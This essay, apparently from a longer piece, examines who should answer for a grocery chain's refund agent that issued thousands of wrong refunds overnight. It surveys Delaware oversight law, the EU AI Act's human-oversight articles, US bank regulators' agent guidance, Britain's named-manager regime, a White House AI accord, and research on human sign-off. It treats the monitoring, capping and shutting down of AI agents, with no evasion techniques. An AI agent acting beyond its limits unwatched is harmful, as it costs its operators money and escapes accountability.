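American company law puts a modest duty on directors. Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, whose courts have held since the *Caremark* case of 1996 that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system for serious risks and must not ignore its warnings. Shareholders who sue have to show bad faith, so they usually lose. In 2019, however, Delaware's Supreme Court let a suit go ahead against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose products had caused a listeria outbreak in which three people died. It did so because the complaint described a board with no food safety committee and no regular discussion of food safety. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court held that executives also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas.

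That would cover the chief operating officer. But courts rarely treat an ordinary business loss as a failure of oversight, and one bad night of refunds looks like an ordinary business loss. The directors would face greater legal risk if it happened again after the board had seen a report on the first night and done nothing.

The European Union's AI Act sets much more specific duties for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies that build these systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the output, override it, and bring the system to a safe halt. Its *Article 26* requires companies that use the systems to give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", keep the system's logs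 for at least six months, and suspend the system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk.

Under these rules, the chain could not simply name its customer service manager as the person responsible, because the manager had no authority over the launch and no support at night. But a grocery refund agent is probably not high-risk. The National Law Review (2026) lists high-risk uses that include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, so an agent that screened the chain's job applicants would be more likely to qualify.

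Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union amended the Act in July. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. The EU said it delayed them because the technical standards and the national authorities that will enforce the rules were not ready in time.

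Banks have the longest experience of managing the risk of faulty models, but American guidance on that risk does not cover AI agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued the bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation to replace guidance from 2011. It excludes generative and agentic AI as too new, and also software that follows fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind it. A bank's refund program would therefore fall outside it whether it was an AI agent or a simple script. Under the bulletin, supervisors will not criticise banks for failing to comply.

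In November the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners, which uses the administration's new name for AI, "super intelligence". OCC (2026) recommends judging an agent by the consequences of failure, how much it may do alone and how closely people watch it. A simple agent that can start payments, such as the refund agent, may thus be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts memos. Banks should also consider keeping records detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's significant actions, and having procedures to suspend it or reverse what it did, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026). But the framework creates no new requirements, and it mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

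American regulators have been asking banks what limits they place on agents, who approves the agents' actions and how a bank would shut one down, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in the Khaleej Times. Brokerage firms face a stricter requirement, because their chief executives must certify the controls that the market access rule requires.

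### Britain's named managers

British financial regulation comes closest to naming a person for each system. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, banks, insurers and other financial firms assign areas of the business to named individuals. When a firm breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager responsible for that area if they show that the manager did not take the steps someone in the post could reasonably have taken. Finn, Stringer and Nakvi point out in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that the regime has never required senior managers to do everything personally. This makes the regime easier to extend to agents than a rule that a person must approve each action.

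The Prudential Regulation Authority used the regime in 2023 to fine Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. In 2018 TSB had moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers couldn't reach their money. Abarca hadn't written the faulty software, but the regulator said he had failed to make sure the bank properly supervised the supplier that ran the move, and had accepted the supplier's word that it was ready on too little evidence. An executive who accepts a vendor's word that an agent is safe would be in a similar position.

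It remains unclear how much evidence senior managers need when they answer for an AI agent. Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on the assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The Mills Review of AI in retail finance concluded in July that the existing framework "remains sound", though Slaughter and May (2026) ask what happens to it when no human is in the loop. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice but no new rules. The FCA also plans a framework covering agents' identity, the authority firms delegate to them and who is accountable, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

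### What firms do in practice

There are few figures on how many firms name a person for each agent. The closest come from a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the FCA. Of the firms using or planning to use AI, 84% said they had someone accountable for their overall approach to it. For individual uses, 72% said their executive leadership was accountable, but most firms listed three or more accountable people or bodies. In the refund case, three accountable people could each have thought that somebody else was reading the mailbox. The survey also predates most agents. It covers an industry where the law requires named managers, so a supermarket would probably do worse.

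By October 2026, 86% of British financial firms used AI, according to The Paypers. The FCA found that some firms had deployed AI tools before working out who was in charge of them, which left gaps in accountability and no clear route for challenging a decision when problems appeared. Others had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, and so had gaps in their records, as the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports. The FCA does not say how many firms these examples represent.

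Evidence on logs is even more limited. In a 2025 survey by SailPoint, only about half of companies said they could track and audit the data their AI agents used, though SailPoint sells software for controlling access to company systems and benefits from a low figure. A firm that can't tell what data an agent read would struggle to explain the refunds, because a list of 6,000 payments would not show that they all came from one unfamiliar delivery code.

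### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies that build AI models signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord has four layers of controls and audits, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding. It originally had no deadlines, but Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed on some in December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

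| Layer | What the companies promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | A roadmap for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| | Minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | A team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

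The auditors have no deadline. Their task, according to the accord's text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), is to assess whether controls "are operating as intended". Knight Capital's review of its own controls before its trading disaster went little further. An auditor who checked only whether the refund agent's $50 limit worked would find that it worked throughout the night.

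MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, vice chair of the administration's AI task force, has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the ability to verify compliance, and has pointed to existing product-liability law. These measures would give the promises more force, but the promises concern the makers of frontier models and would not settle who at the chain should have been awake at ten o'clock.

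### Whether a signature improves decisions

After a night like this, many firms would require a person to sign off each refund. At 30 seconds each, one clerk would need three hours and 20 minutes for a normal night's 400. On the faulty night, a clerk who accepted every request at that pace could have approved at most 960 in eight hours, so the chain would have lost no more than about $38,000. The clerk would probably also have wondered why so many orders had gone missing. But a software limit of 120 refunds an hour would have kept the loss to the same amount without a clerk, and the proposed cap would have kept it to $20,000.

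How much the signer's judgement adds depends on how good the signer is compared with the software. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both. A clerk who knows that a delivery van broke down may therefore improve on the agent's decision, while one who sees only the agent's summary probably won't.

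Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and concluded that people mostly can't do the checking the policies expect, and that requiring it makes faulty systems look safer than they are. Specialists on the AI Act have made a similar complaint. One told the IAPP, for *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea." Article 14 of the Act doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer must catch, which makes compliance hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses this problem.

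A signature does make it easier to hold someone responsible. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer who signed the brief had not done the research or read the cases. His signature didn't prevent the error, but it made clear that he had to answer for it. Human approval is less useful for this purpose when the person is anonymous. According to a note in the OCC's framework, AI helped to prepare it and the text was "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human", but the note doesn't name that person.

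### Naming a person for the limits

The chain could instead make one person answer for the whole refund system, including the limits, the alerts and the decision to run it at night. Here that person should be the chief operating officer, who had the power to delay the launch. Before the launch, the officer would have to show that there was a cap, somebody had tested the stop switch, and a person was on call. If someone on call had read the alert at half past ten and stopped the agent by eleven, the loss would have been about $30,000.

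The experiment by Skitka and colleagues gives some reason to expect this to work, since people did better when they had to answer for results. But its participants were students at a screen, and a chief operating officer answers for dozens of systems. If a named executive has an hour a week to cover 60 agents, each gets one minute, and naming the executive means little. Large firms would need to name people further down the organisation and give them authority to match.

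A person named as responsible may also become too cautious. A cap of $5,000 a night would protect the officer, but it would cut off legitimate refunds on any night slightly busier than normal. The chain could discourage this by holding the same person responsible for late refunds as well as wrong ones.

The greater danger is that the officer becomes a moral crumple zone, blamed for decisions that someone else controlled. If the chief executive had overruled the officer's request for three more weeks, blaming the officer would repeat the mistake of blaming the customer service manager. The chain of responsibility would need to show who refused what and when, and to name the new officer whenever the post changes hands. Britain's rules require banks and larger financial firms to take reasonable steps to give an incoming senior manager the information the job needs. For the refund agent, the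 handover note would include the cap that has not been built and the mailbox that nobody reads at night.
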